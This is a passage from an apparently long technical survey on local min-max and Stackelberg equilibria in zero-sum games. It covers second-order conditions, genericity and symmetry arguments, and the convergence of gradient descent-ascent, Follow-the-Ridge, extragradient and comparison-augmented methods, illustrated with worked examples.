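In a zero-sum game, f1 = f and f2 = -f. The two minus signs in r'(x) cancel, leaving r'(x) = -(f_yy)^-1 f_yx. The follower's first-order condition becomes f_y = 0, and f_y is also the factor D_y f1 in the second term of the leader's total derivative. That term is therefore zero at the follower's best response, and

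Df(x, r(x)) = f_x(x, r(x)).

The follower's reply is a local maximum of f in y, so the slope of f in y is zero there, and a small change in the reply leaves f unchanged to first order. The total derivative therefore equals the ordinary partial derivative at that point. This envelope argument fails in a general-sum game, because the leader's cost can still have a nonzero slope in y at the follower's reply.

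The leader's partial and total derivatives are equal only along the response curve. In the earlier game f = -x² + 5xy - y², the reply y = 5x/2 leaves the leader with 5.25x². At x = 0.1 and y = 0.25, the partial derivative -2x + 5y is 1.05, which is also the derivative of 5.25x² at 0.1. At x = 0.1 and y = 0, where the follower has not yet replied, the partial derivative is -0.2, but the formula for the total derivative still gives 1.05. To reduce f, the leader would increase x if it followed the partial derivative and decrease x if it followed the total derivative.

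The follower's reply does matter at second order. Differentiating f_x(x, r(x)) once more gives

f_xx + f_xy r'(x) = f_xx - f_xy (f_yy)^-1 f_yx,

which is the Schur complement. Differentiating f(x, r(x)) twice from scratch would also produce a term with the second derivative of r, but f_y multiplies that term, so it is zero.

The coincidence follows in both directions. Suppose first that (a, b) is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

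1. The follower's conditions are f_y = 0 and f_yy negative definite, because f2 = -f.
2. Since f_y = 0, the leader's total derivative is f_x. It is zero by assumption, so the point is stationary.
3. The second derivative of the leader's cost is the Schur complement, which is therefore positive definite.

These are the three requirements for a strict local min-max equilibrium. Conversely, suppose (a, b) is a strict local min-max equilibrium. Since f_yy is negative definite, it is invertible, and the implicit function theorem gives r. The total derivative is zero because f_x and f_y are both zero, and the leader's second derivative is positive definite because it equals the Schur complement.

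Such a point is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium on small enough neighbourhoods. Because f is strictly concave in y near b, r(x) is the follower's only best reply in a small V when x is close to a. The leader minimises f(x, r(x)), which has a strict local minimum at a, so no nearby x is better.

### Where they differ

Fiez and colleagues (2019) equate differential Stackelberg equilibria with local min-max equilibria of smooth functions, but Jin and colleagues noted that this holds only for strict local min-max equilibria. Zhang and colleagues show that when f_yy is invertible, a point (a, b) is a local min-max equilibrium exactly if f_y is zero and f_yy is negative definite there, and a is a local minimum of f(x, r(x)), where r(x) is the follower's local best response. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium also needs positive curvature at that minimum. In the game f = x⁴ - y², for example,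 the follower always replies with y = 0, so the leader minimizes x⁴. The origin is a local min-max equilibrium but not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, because x⁴ has zero curvature there.

When f_yy is singular, the response curve may not be differentiable, even if f is smooth. Zhang and colleagues give the example f = xy³ - y⁶. The best reply is r(x) = (x/2)^(1/3), whose slope becomes infinite at x = 0, so r'(0) does not exist. Substituting this reply into f still gives the leader a smooth objective, x²/4, with positive curvature. All the second derivatives of f are zero at the origin, so a test that uses only these derivatives cannot detect the equilibrium.

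In the 1960s, Danskin published a more general form of the envelope argument that allows the follower to have several equally good replies. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the local maximum function g_ε, the best value the follower can get without moving more than ε from b. When the leader moves from a in some direction, g_ε initially changes at the highest rate that f_x gives in that direction among the tied replies. With a single best reply, this rate is f_x in that direction. If several replies tie, the rate can be positive in every direction, and g_ε then has a kink at the leader's minimum instead of being smooth there.

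### Fixed and shrinking neighbourhoods

The definition of a local Stackelberg equilibrium does not limit the size of the neighbourhoods U and V, whereas in a local min-max equilibrium the radius within which the follower can reply shrinks to zero as the leader's deviation does. This difference matters even in zero-sum games, where the version with fixed neighbourhoods amounts to Evtushenko's 1974 definition.

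In the game f = xy, with x and y both between -1 and 1, (0, 1) is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and also a local one if U and V cover the whole range. But the slope of f in x at this point is 1, so if the follower can only make small adjustments, the leader gains by lowering x slightly. The point is therefore not a local min-max equilibrium.

Fixed neighbourhoods make existence easier to guarantee. Fiez and colleagues note that the existence result for closed and bounded sets carries over to them. For example, the game f = y² - 2xy has no local min-max equilibrium on the square from -1 to 1, but it has a local Stackelberg equilibrium at (0, 1) if V is the whole interval.

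To make the two definitions agree, one can require the equilibrium to survive however small V becomes, while allowing U to shrink with it.

### Almost all smooth games

The agreement is useful because strict equilibria are not a rare special case. Fiez and colleagues (2020) prove that for a generic smooth f, every local Stackelberg equilibrium of the zero-sum game is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Their theorem follows a similar result for Nash equilibria, which Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) prove in full in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*.

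In this result, "generic" means that the property holds for an open and dense set of functions. The set is open if every function close enough to a member, in its values and its derivatives, is also a member. It is dense if an arbitrarily small change can turn any other function into a member.

The idea behind the proof is to count equations and unknowns. Suppose the two players control m numbers in total.

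1. A stationary point solves m equations, one for each slope, in m unknowns.
2. If f_yy is also singular there, its determinant is zero, which adds another equation. A system of m + 1 equations in m unknowns normally has no solution. The jet transversality theorem, a result from differential topology, makes this precise: for generic f, no stationary point has a singular f_yy.
3. The same count shows that, for generic f, the full Hessian is invertible at every stationary point.
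4. When f_yy is invertible, the determinant of the full Hessian is the determinant of f_yy times that of the Schur complement. The Schur complement is therefore invertible too.
5. At a local min-max equilibrium, f_yy has no upward curvature and, if it is invertible, the Schur complement has no downward curvature. Since neither has a direction of zero curvature, f_yy must be negative definite and the Schur complement positive definite.

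The last step uses necessary conditions that hold when the neighbourhoods can shrink. With large fixed neighbourhoods, the theorem is false as stated, and the game f = 0.2xy - cos y is a counterexample. On its full rectangle, the global solution (0, -π) is a local Stackelberg equilibrium, but it is not stationary, so it is not a differential one. A small change to f shifts the value of x at which the follower's two peaks are equally high, but such a value still exists. Every game in an open set therefore has an equilibrium of this kind, so assuming that the game is generic does not exclude such equilibria.

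Differential Stackelberg equilibria also persist when f changes slightly, a property called structural stability. Fiez and colleagues prove that for any smooth function g and small enough t, the zero-sum game with f + tg has exactly one differential Stackelberg equilibrium near the original one. This again follows from the implicit function theorem. Because the Hessian is invertible, the solution of the stationarity equations moves smoothly with t, and the curvatures keep their signs if t is small. For example, adding 0.1x to -x² + 5xy - y² moves the equilibrium from the origin to about x = -0.0095, y = -0.024. Their theorem covers only changes that keep the game zero-sum.

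Fiez and colleagues describe the exceptions to their genericity theorem as a set of measure zero, and Mazumdar and Ratliff use similar words. This suggests that a randomly chosen game would almost never be an exception, which openness and density do not establish. On the number line, one can put a tiny open interval around every fraction so that the lengths of the intervals add up to less than one thousandth. The union of these intervals is open and dense, yet it misses almost all of the line. *Pure or Unstable* (2026), which studies Stackelberg games with finitely many actions, uses "generic" in the probabilistic sense and notes that this is stronger than holding on a dense set. Finite games have a standard measure because each one is a finite list of payoffs, but the space of all smooth functions has none.

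### Two games outside the theorem

Fiez and colleagues give the simplest exception, f = xy. The origin is a local Nash equilibrium because f is zero whenever either player stays at 0, so it is also a local min-max equilibrium. But f is linear in y, so f_yy is zero everywhere and no point can be a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. When the follower plays its best reply within ε, the leader's cost is ε|x|, which is not differentiable at 0.

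What happens to this equilibrium under a small change depends on the change. Let c be a small positive number.

| Game | Effect on the equilibrium at the origin |
|---|---|
| xy - (c/2)y² | It becomes a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The reply is x/c and the Schur complement is 1/c. |
| xy + (c/2)y² | It disappears, because y = 0 is now a local minimum for the follower, who is maximising. |
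| xy - (c/2)x² | It is no longer a local Nash equilibrium, but it is still a local min-max equilibrium. The reply y = cx/2 brings f back to zero. |

Mazumdar and Ratliff use the last change, in any number of dimensions, to show that bilinear games such as xy are not structurally stable. For such games, Fiez and colleagues suggest regularising their learning method with a small perturbation that removes the degeneracy. The first two rows show that the sign of this perturbation matters.

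In the game f = sin(x + y), the follower's curvature causes no trouble. On the crests, f_xx, f_yy and f_xy are all -1, so the Schur complement is

-1 - (-1)(-1)^-1(-1) = 0.

The follower can bring f back to 1 for any x, so the leader's objective is constant in x. The crest points are therefore local min-max equilibria but not differential Stackelberg equilibria.

The crests are lines of equilibria, and a slight change to the cost can remove all of these equilibria. If the cost becomes sin(x + y) + tx, the leader's cost after the follower's reply is 1 + tx, which has no minimum for any nonzero t. If the added term is instead tx² with t positive, only the crest points at x = 0 remain equilibria, and they are differential Stackelberg equilibria with a Schur complement of 2t. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) contains a similar example for simultaneous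 play, in which an arbitrarily small perturbation removes a continuum of differential Nash equilibria.

### Symmetries and redundant weights

The equilibria of sin(x + y) form lines because the function has a symmetry, in that increasing x and reducing y by the same amount leaves f unchanged. The architecture of neural networks creates similar symmetries. For example, if a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not affect the network's output.

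Such a symmetry rules out differential Stackelberg equilibria almost everywhere. If it acts on the follower's weights, each best reply lies on a curve of replies with the same value of f, so f_yy has a direction of zero curvature. If it acts on the leader's weights, the leader can move along a curve without changing f for any reply, so the Schur complement has a direction of zero curvature. The only possible exceptions are points that the symmetry leaves fixed, such as those where all of a unit's weights are zero. The same reasoning applies if a model has so many parameters that a continuous range of settings produces identical outputs on all the data that enter f.

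Mazumdar and Ratliff's example is rock-paper-scissors. Each player has one weight per action, and a softmax function turns the three weights into probabilities. At the equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Adding the same number to all three of a player's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a continuum of weights corresponds to this equilibrium. When both players followed their gradients, the first player's strategy circled the equilibrium. Mazumdar and Ratliff then added to the objective 0.001 times the difference between the squared lengths of the two weight vectors. With this change, the first player moved away from the equilibrium and ended up always choosing the same action.

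Even without the redundancy, this game would not be generic. Fixing one weight for each player at zero would leave only one setting of the weights that produces the equilibrium. But every strategy has the same expected payoff against an opponent who plays each action with probability 1/3, so f_yy would still be zero.

The genericity theorem therefore gives little assurance about a particular family of models. It concerns all smooth functions near f, most of which lack the symmetry. Changing the data or the loss but not the network architecture usually preserves the symmetry, and with it the zero curvature. Mazumdar and Ratliff make a similar point about zero-sum games, which form a negligible part of all two-player games. A result about almost all games could be false for every zero-sum game, so they needed a separate proof, and neural network objectives would also need one for each kind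 of network.

A developer can avoid this problem by penalizing the size of the weights, which breaks both the scaling and softmax symmetries. The game is still zero-sum if f becomes f + λ|x|² - λ|y|² for some small positive λ. Alternatively, the developer can keep the original game and use the wider definition of a local min-max equilibrium, which allows flat directions.

### Strict local Nash equilibria as a subset

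In a zero-sum game, every strict local Nash equilibrium is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, because it is stationary, f_yy is negative definite, and the Schur complement is at least as large as f_xx, which is positive definite. Fiez and colleagues proved this in 2019 for differential Nash equilibria (their name for strict local Nash equilibria) that are stable under gradient play. Mazumdar and Ratliff showed that all differential Nash equilibria in zero-sum games are stable in this sense, so this condition is unnecessary. Fiez (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making in Competitive and Uncertain Systems*, states that in these games local Nash equilibria are local Stackelberg equilibria and differential Nash equilibria are differential Stackelberg equilibria.

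The sets of differential Nash and differential Stackelberg equilibria are equal exactly when f_xx is positive definite at every differential Stackelberg equilibrium. This holds if f is strongly convex in x, meaning that its curvature in x never falls below some positive level. It also holds if f_xy is zero at all these points, because the Schur complement is then just f_xx. Without this second-order interaction between the players, the follower has no reply that could discourage the leader from deviating.

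The 2019 paper claims that differential Stackelberg and differential Nash equilibria coincide in all convex-concave games because f_xx is positive definite at their stationary points. But convexity only guarantees that f_xx is positive semidefinite. For example, f = xy - y²/2 is linear, and therefore convex, in x and strictly concave in y. The follower's best response is y = x, so the leader minimizes x²/2. The origin is therefore a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, with a Schur complement of 1, but it is not a differential Nash equilibrium because f_xx is 0.

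The origin is still a local Nash equilibrium in this game, because f stays at zero if only the leader moves. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that in convex-concave games, the local Nash equilibria and the local min-max equilibria are the same points, provided that neither definition requires strict curvature. All of these points are also global solutions.

In other zero-sum games, a local min-max equilibrium is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when it would remain an equilibrium if the follower moved first. Zhang and colleagues show that a point is a local Nash equilibrium if it is a local equilibrium both when x moves first and when y moves first. The converse also holds, since a local Nash equilibrium is a local equilibrium under either order.

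## Which of these points do gradient methods find in zero-sum games?

In machine learning, players usually search for an equilibrium by taking small gradient steps. This method can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, or move away from one that is. Its behavior near a stationary point depends on the curvatures there and on each player's learning rate.

### Stability and eigenvalues

In gradient descent-ascent, both players move at once. If γ is the leader's learning rate and τ is the timescale ratio, each step is

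x ← x - γ f_x(x, y)

y ← y + τγ f_y(x, y).

When γ is small, the steps stay close to a smooth path called the flow, along which x changes at the rate -f_x and y at the rate τf_y. Near a stationary point, these rates are approximately linear in the displacement from the point. The coefficients form a matrix, the Jacobian, with rows

(-f_xx, -f_xy) and (τf_yx, τf_yy).

The eigenvalues of this matrix, which can be complex, determine what happens to a small displacement. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which part of the displacement grows, or shrinks if it is negative. A nonzero imaginary part makes the players circle the point. If every real part is negative, the displacement dies out and the point is stable. If any real part is positive, the players move away from the point from almost every nearby start.

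When each player controls a single number, there are two eigenvalues. Both have negative real parts exactly when their sum is negative and their product is positive. The sum is τf_yy - f_xx, and the product is τ(f_xy² - f_xx f_yy).

The earlier game f = -x² + 5xy - y² has a strict local min-max equilibrium at the origin. The eigenvalues have sum 2 - 2τ and product 21τ. The product is always positive, so convergence depends on the sum. At τ = 1 the sum is zero and the eigenvalues are about ±4.6i, so the flow circles the origin without getting closer, and gradient steps of any fixed size spiral outwards. When τ is above 1, the sum is negative and the players converge if the steps are small enough. For f = -3x² + 5xy - y², the origin is again a strict equilibrium, with a Schur complement of 6.5, but the sum is 6 - 2τ, so τ has to be above 3 for the players to converge.

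In general, the product at a strict equilibrium is always positive, and the point is stable if τ is greater than f_xx / f_yy. In both examples, f curves downward in x, so the leader's own gradient pushes it away from the origin, and the follower has to react fast enough to bring it back. At a strict local Nash equilibrium, f_xx is positive and f_yy is negative, so every positive τ satisfies this condition. Jin and colleagues state that strict local Nash equilibria are also stable for every τ in higher dimensions.

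### Stable points that are not equilibria

Gradient descent-ascent can also converge to points that are not local min-max equilibria. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, give the example f(x, y) = 3x² + 4xy + y², where the leader minimises over x and the follower maximises over y. If τ is the ratio of the follower's step size to the leader's, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the gradient dynamics have sum 2τ - 6 and product 4τ, so the origin is stable for any τ below 3. But f_yy = 2, so the follower is at a minimum there.

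The origin is an equilibrium of this game if y moves first. The best reply to y is x = -2y/3, which gives f = -y²/3, and this is largest at y = 0. Gradient descent-ascent can therefore solve the max-min problem instead of the min-max problem if y, the follower in the min-max problem, learns too slowly. This fits Ian Goodfellow's remark that GAN training often behaves like max-min.

With more variables, a stable point need not be an equilibrium under either order of play. An example comes from Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. Each player controls two numbers, and up to a constant factor the function is

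f = (x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁²) + (-½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ - y₂²).

The first bracket has a max-min equilibrium at the origin, which is stable for τ below 2. The second has a min-max equilibrium there, which is stable for τ above 1/2. For any ratio τ between 1/2 and 2, including τ = 1, both players converge to the origin, which is not an equilibrium of the combined game under either order. The origin becomes unstable when τ is above 2.

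### How large the ratio has to be

No single ratio τ makes gradient descent-ascent stable at the strict local min-max equilibria of every game. For any fixed τ, the game f = -(τ + 1)x² + bxy - y² has such an equilibrium at the origin if b is large enough, but gradient descent-ascent with that ratio moves away from it. Jin and colleagues therefore let τ tend to infinity and proved that, in this limit, the stable points of the flow are exactly the strict local min-max equilibria, except possibly for some stationary points where f_yy is singular.

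The reason is that the eigenvalues separate into two groups as τ grows. One group approaches the negatives of the Schur complement's eigenvalues, and the other is approximately τ times the eigenvalues of f_yy. The leader barely moves while the follower climbs to its best nearby reply r(x), so in effect the leader descends f(x, r(x)), whose curvature is the Schur complement. When τ is large, all the eigenvalues are negative if the Schur complement is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite, which are the conditions for a strict equilibrium. For f = -x² + 5xy - y² at τ = 100, the eigenvalues are about -11.2 and -186.8, and the approximation gives -10.5 and -200.

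An infinite ratio is impractical, but Fiez and Ratliff proved that a finite one is enough. If f_yy and the Schur complement are both invertible at a stationary point, there is a finite threshold τ* such that the point is stable for every ratio τ above τ* if and only if it is a strict local min-max equilibrium. They also proved that a point that is stable at τ = 1 but is not a strict equilibrium becomes unstable beyond some finite ratio.

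Fiez and Ratliff add a way to compute τ*, along with rates of convergence. They present these theorems as filling a gap between the known cases of τ = 1 and τ tending to infinity, but the existence of a finite threshold already follows from Jin and colleagues' theorem, because it defines the limit through points that are stable for all ratios beyond some finite value.

Finding τ* means finding the ratios at which the real part of an eigenvalue changes from negative to positive. This reduces to finding the largest positive real eigenvalue of another matrix, whose number of rows is the number of leader variables times the number of follower variables. If each player controls one number, that matrix has a single entry, f_xx / f_yy. For two networks with a million weights each, it would have a trillion rows. The calculation also requires the curvatures at the equilibrium, which developers don't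 know until they have found the equilibrium. So although the theorem explains why letting the follower learn faster can help, developers still have to find a good ratio by trial and error.

A very large ratio τ also has a drawback, because it requires a small step size γ. Fiez and Ratliff show that gradient steps converge near a stable point if γ is below 2|Re λ| / |λ|² for every eigenvalue λ. In the game f = -x² + 5xy - y², this allows γ up to about 0.048 at τ = 2 and about 0.09 near τ = 23, where the eigenvalues become real and the players stop circling. At τ = 100, the limit falls to 0.011, because the follower's steps would otherwise overshoot.

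In practice, players usually estimate their gradients from random samples of the data. Fiez and Ratliff prove that a fixed ratio above τ* still gives local convergence with probability one if the estimation errors average to zero and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Earlier results of this kind required the ratio to grow without limit. According to Fiez and Ratliff, a growing ratio works badly in GANs because the discriminator settles too quickly and the generator stops making progress. Their guarantees cover only starting points near an equilibrium, and they note that the players may still end up in a cycle elsewhere.

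### Stackelberg gradient dynamics

Instead of waiting for a fast follower, the leader can take the follower's reply into account directly. The method of Fiez and colleagues does this by using the total derivative of the leader's cost. In a zero-sum game, each step is as follows:

1. Compute the slopes f_x and f_y and the second derivatives f_xy and f_yy at the current point.
2. Compute the leader's total derivative, Df = f_x - f_xy (f_yy)^-1 f_y.
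3. Update the leader: x ← x - γDf.
4. Update the follower: y ← y + τγ f_y, with τ above 1.

To find the stable points, differentiate Df at a stationary point. With respect to x, the result is the Schur complement, which we can call S. With respect to y, it is

f_xy - f_xy (f_yy)^-1 f_yy = 0.

(The terms that contain derivatives of f_xy and f_yy are all multiplied by f_y, which is zero at a stationary point.) The Jacobian of the flow therefore has rows

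(-S, 0) and (τf_yx, τf_yy).

The block of zeros makes this matrix block triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks, -S and τf_yy. Both blocks are symmetric, so all the eigenvalues are real and the players do not circle the point. The eigenvalues are all negative exactly when S is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite. When f_yy is invertible, the stable points are exactly the differential Stackelberg equilibria, whatever the ratio.

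In the game f = -x² + 5xy - y², the total derivative is

-2x + 5y + 2.5(5x - 2y) = 10.5x.

The follower's current choice cancels out of the leader's update, and the leader moves directly toward 0. Without timescale separation, the flow has eigenvalues -10.5 and -2, while gradient descent-ascent circles the origin. The table compares the two methods on the games above.

| Game | Strict min-max equilibrium at the origin? | Gradient descent-ascent is stable for | Eigenvalues of the Stackelberg flow at τ = 1 |
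|---|---|---|---|
| -x² + 5xy - y² | Yes | τ above 1 | -10.5 and -2 |
| -3x² + 5xy - y² | Yes | τ above 3 | -6.5 and -2 |
| 3x² + 4xy + y² | No | τ below 3 | 2 and 2 |

Fiez and colleagues also bound the speed of convergence near an equilibrium. Let α be the smallest eigenvalue of either -f_yy or S/τ, and let β be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the full Hessian of f. With suitable step sizes, the distance to the equilibrium after k steps is at most proportional to

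(1 - α²/(2β²))^k.

In the first game in the table, β is 7, and α is 2 for ratios up to 5.25. The bound therefore shrinks by about 4% per step, so reducing it by a factor of a thousand takes roughly 170 steps. If f is almost flat in some direction of y, α is close to zero and the guarantee becomes very weak.

Fiez and colleagues prove that, when started farther away, the method almost never converges to a saddle point of its own dynamics. They assume that the update changes at a bounded rate over the whole space. This is hard to satisfy if f_yy can become singular along the way, because the update then divides by numbers close to zero.

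Inverting f_yy also takes a lot of computation. If the follower has a million weights, its Hessian has a trillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The usual approach is to solve the required linear equation with an iterative method such as conjugate gradient, which uses only products of the Hessian and a vector and so never forms the matrix. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients. This makes each training step feasible, but it still takes many times more computation than a step of gradient descent-ascent, and the answer is only approximate.

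### Follow-the-Ridge

Wang and colleagues change the follower's update instead of the leader's. They call the follower's response curve a ridge, because every point on it is a local maximum of f in y. Every local min-max equilibrium lies on a ridge. But if the leader moves while the players are on the ridge, gradient descent-ascent leaves the follower in place, because the slope of f in y is zero there, and the players are no longer on the ridge.

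Follow-the-Ridge adds a correction that moves the follower along with the leader:

x ← x - γ f_x

y ← y + τγ f_y + γ (f_yy)^-1 f_yx f_x.

The last term is r'(x), the slope of the response curve, multiplied by the leader's step. In the game f = -x² + 5xy - y², the ridge is the line y = 2.5x. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.25, the leader's slope is 1.05, so x moves by -1.05γ. The correction moves y by -2.625γ, 2.5 times as far, so the players stay on the line.

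At a stationary point, this method's Jacobian has the same eigenvalues as that of the Stackelberg dynamics. A change of coordinates makes the Jacobian block triangular, with -S and τf_yy again on the diagonal. Wang and colleagues conclude that, if f_yy is invertible and the learning rates are suitable, every strictly stable point of the method is a local min-max equilibrium. Conversely, to first order, small displacements from any local min-max equilibrium do not grow.

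Momentum, which repeats part of the previous step in each new one, often speeds up ordinary minimisation. It also helps here because the eigenvalues are real. Let α and β be as before, with τ = 1, and let κ = β/α. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed near an equilibrium is of order κ² without momentum and κ with it. If κ is 100, momentum cuts the number from tens of thousands to hundreds, up to constant factors. They point out that gradient descent-ascent can't benefit in the same way when its eigenvalues are complex.

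They compared Follow-the-Ridge with five other methods on three games with one variable per player:

- **f = -3x² + 4xy - y².** The origin is a strict equilibrium. Follow-the-Ridge, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment converged to it. Gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and optimistic mirror descent diverged.
- **f = 3x² + 4xy + y².** The origin is not an equilibrium. Every method except Follow-the-Ridge converged to it.
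- **A sixth-degree polynomial multiplied by an exponential.** The origin is an equilibrium. Follow-the-Ridge reached it, and the other methods appeared to enter cycles around it.

A ratio τ above 3 would have corrected both of gradient descent-ascent's failures in the first two games, making it converge in the first and move away in the second. Follow-the-Ridge doesn't require knowing this threshold, but it needs the inverse Hessian at every step. Wang and colleagues approximated this inverse with conjugate gradient in small GANs, and the gradients shrank faster than under gradient descent-ascent. However, the images from the more realistic test did not look clearly better.

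### When the follower's Hessian is singular

All the guarantees so far require f_yy to be invertible. Without that, the Stackelberg and Follow-the-Ridge updates are undefined. Gradient descent-ascent is still defined, but for some functions it fails at every ratio. For f = xy, the eigenvalues of its flow are ±i√τ, so the players circle the equilibrium at the origin however fast the follower learns, and with any fixed step size they spiral outwards. For f = -x² + 2xy, the eigenvalues sum to 2 at every ratio, so the origin is always unstable, even though it is a calm local min-max equilibrium.

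An older method called extragradient handles some of these cases. The players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and use those gradients to take the real step from where they started. In the game f = xy with both learning rates at 0.5, a step of gradient descent-ascent increases the distance to the origin by about 12%, while a step of extragradient reduces it by about 10%. The extragradient step turns inwards because its gradients are computed further along the rotation.

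Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, combined this method with a timescale ratio. They first had to replace the Schur complement, which does not exist when f_yy is singular. If f is flat in some direction of y and the leader's move tilts f in that direction, the follower can offset the move by going far enough along it, so such moves need no test. For the leader's other moves, they use a version of the Schur complement with a generalised inverse, called the restricted Schur complement. At every calm local min-max equilibrium, this matrix has no direction of downward curvature, and f_yy has no direction of upward curvature. When the players have no constraints, this condition is equivalent to the one Ma and colleagues derived for calm equilibria, but its form suits an eigenvalue analysis.

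Their main local theorem is that, under mild nondegeneracy assumptions, two-timescale extragradient converges to points that satisfy these conditions if τ is large enough. It almost never converges to a stationary point that violates them. Let L be a bound on the second derivatives of f, and let η be the follower's learning rate, so that the leader's is η/τ. The theorem requires η to be below 1/L but above a minimum that depends on the equilibrium. The minimum is necessary because extragradient with very small steps follows the same flow as gradient descent-ascent, and so fails in the same cases.

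At some equilibria, the two requirements on η conflict. In the game f = -x² + 2xy, extragradient with a large ratio converges to the origin only if η is above 1/2, but 1/L is about 0.31, so the theorem excludes this equilibrium. Weakening the first term to -x²/4 lowers the minimum η to 1/8 and raises 1/L to about 0.44, and extragradient then converges to the origin for any η between those values. Gradient descent-ascent does not converge to the origin in either game.

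### Passing the tests without being an equilibrium

A more basic problem is that extragradient may converge to points that are not equilibria. In the earlier game f = -x² + 2xy + y³, for example, a point satisfies the second-order conditions even though the follower gains by moving. Checking the eigenvalues that determine whether extragradient converges cannot rule this out.

Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) presented the title question of *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?* as an open problem. A first-order method uses only values and gradients of f, so it requires little enough computation to be practical for large networks. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent is a first-order method that finds local minima from almost every starting point under mild conditions. Min-max problems had no known counterpart that covered equilibria with singular f_yy.

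Chae and colleagues also suggested that the definition of a local min-max equilibrium might be part of the problem. In the game f = -x² + 2xy, with y restricted to between -1 and 1, the follower's best reply leaves the leader with |x|(2 - |x|), which falls without limit as |x| grows beyond 2. The game therefore has no global solution, yet the origin is a local one. They propose an alternative definition that lets the follower reply only in directions where f_yy gives nonzero curvature. Under this definition the origin is no longer a solution, and the second-order conditions become simpler. But it also rules out available replies that would undo the leader's gain, which is hard to reconcile with a follower that responds as well as it can. They offer the alternative as a starting point for discussion.

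### Adding function comparisons

In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi published a partial solution that keeps the original definition. Their method, Comparison-Augmented Gradient Descent Ascent, compares values of f to check whether the follower could do better nearby. It adds an auxiliary variable v, a slowly moving copy of y. With η = 1/(4L), each step works as follows:

1. The leader moves to x - (η/τ) f_x.
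2. The follower provisionally moves to y + η(f_y - s(y - v)), where s is a small positive number.
3. The copy moves towards the follower, to v + (ηs/τ)(y - v).
4. The method picks a random point within distance ℓ of the follower's provisional choice. If f is higher there by more than a certain margin, given the leader's new x, the follower moves to that point instead.

The pull towards v in the second step has the same effect as subtracting (s/2)|y - v|² from the follower's objective. This adds downward curvature in directions where f_yy has none, so the method can converge to equilibria such as the one in f = xy. At a stationary point, v equals y and the pull disappears, so the stationary points are still those of the original game.

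The fourth step removes the false equilibria. Near a point where the follower could gain by moving, a random move will sooner or later find an improvement of roughly constant size. The margin shrinks to zero as the gradient does, so it eventually falls below this improvement and the follower jumps away.

Near a true equilibrium, the same test must not let random moves divert the follower, so the margin shrinks only as fast as the square root of the gradient. In the game f = xy, a random move can gain at most ℓ|x|, while the margin is at least ℓ√(ℓ|x|). Once |x| is smaller than ℓ, the margin is larger than any possible gain. When Hu and Simchi-Levi set the margin to zero, the follower in the median run accepted about 1,000 random moves in 2,000 steps and never settled. With the margin, it accepted none and the players converged.

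Hu and Simchi-Levi also tested their method on two games in which the origin satisfies the second-order conditions but is not an equilibrium. From 30 starting points close to the origin, their method moved away and approached the true equilibria. Two-timescale extragradient and a later variant did not, and in the simpler game both converged to the origin. Hu and Simchi-Levi's method also converged to the origin in that game when they removed the comparisons.

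Two theorems describe the method's convergence, and both assume that f has continuous second derivatives with a known bound L. In the first, which is local, the method converges to a calm equilibrium with an invertible full Hessian if it starts close enough, and the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. This holds even if f_yy is singular. In the second, the method can start from any point that is not stationary, and it converges to a calm equilibrium with probability one if f has at least one such equilibrium and the full Hessian is invertible at every stationary point.

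Suitable values of s, τ and ℓ depend on the unknown equilibrium, so the full method tries a sequence of values and restarts whenever its steps fail to shrink on schedule. After enough failures near the current point, it restarts from random points across the whole space. The second theorem relies on one of these random restarts eventually landing near an equilibrium, and Hu and Simchi-Levi give no bound on how long that takes. With many variables it could take extremely long, and the known hardness results rule out a fast general method. Their experiments used fixed settings without restarts, on games with at most four variables.

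The assumptions also exclude many neural networks. The symmetries that make f_yy singular usually make the full Hessian singular too, because they produce curves of stationary points. Hu and Simchi-Levi list these degenerate equilibria, and equilibria that are not calm, as open problems. They also leave open how to choose the margin when the players can only estimate gradients and values of f from samples, as in most machine learning.

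## How hard is it to find one from an arbitrary starting point?

Most guarantees for gradient methods hold only if the players start near an equilibrium. Hu and Simchi-Levi's global guarantee does not bound the search time. In ordinary minimisation, the starting point matters little because gradient descent reaches an approximate stationary point from anywhere. In min-max problems, gradient methods can instead end up in a cycle that contains no stationary point, and in the worst case no method of any kind finds even an approximate stationary point quickly.

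### Cycles that attract the players

In minimisation, every small enough gradient step lowers f, so the path can never return to a point it has left. In a min-max problem, one player lowers f while the other raises it, and the two can come back to where they started. The flow of gradient descent-ascent circles the origin on f = xy, though the extragradient method escapes this cycle. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows that a tiny change to the game can create a cycle that is much harder to escape.

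Their example is f = xy + c(y²/2 - y⁴/4), where c is a small positive number. With equal learning rates, x changes at the rate -y and y at the rate x + c(y - y³). Half the squared distance from the origin therefore changes at the rate

x(-y) + y(x + c(y - y³)) = c(y² - y⁴).

The rotation cancels out, and only a slow drift inwards or outwards remains. Over one turn around a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8, so the average drift is c(r²/2 - 3r⁴/8), which is zero when r² = 4/3. Inside that circle the players drift outwards, and outside it they drift inwards, so from either side they settle into a loop with a radius of about 1.15. They keep circling the origin, which is the only stationary point, without reaching it.

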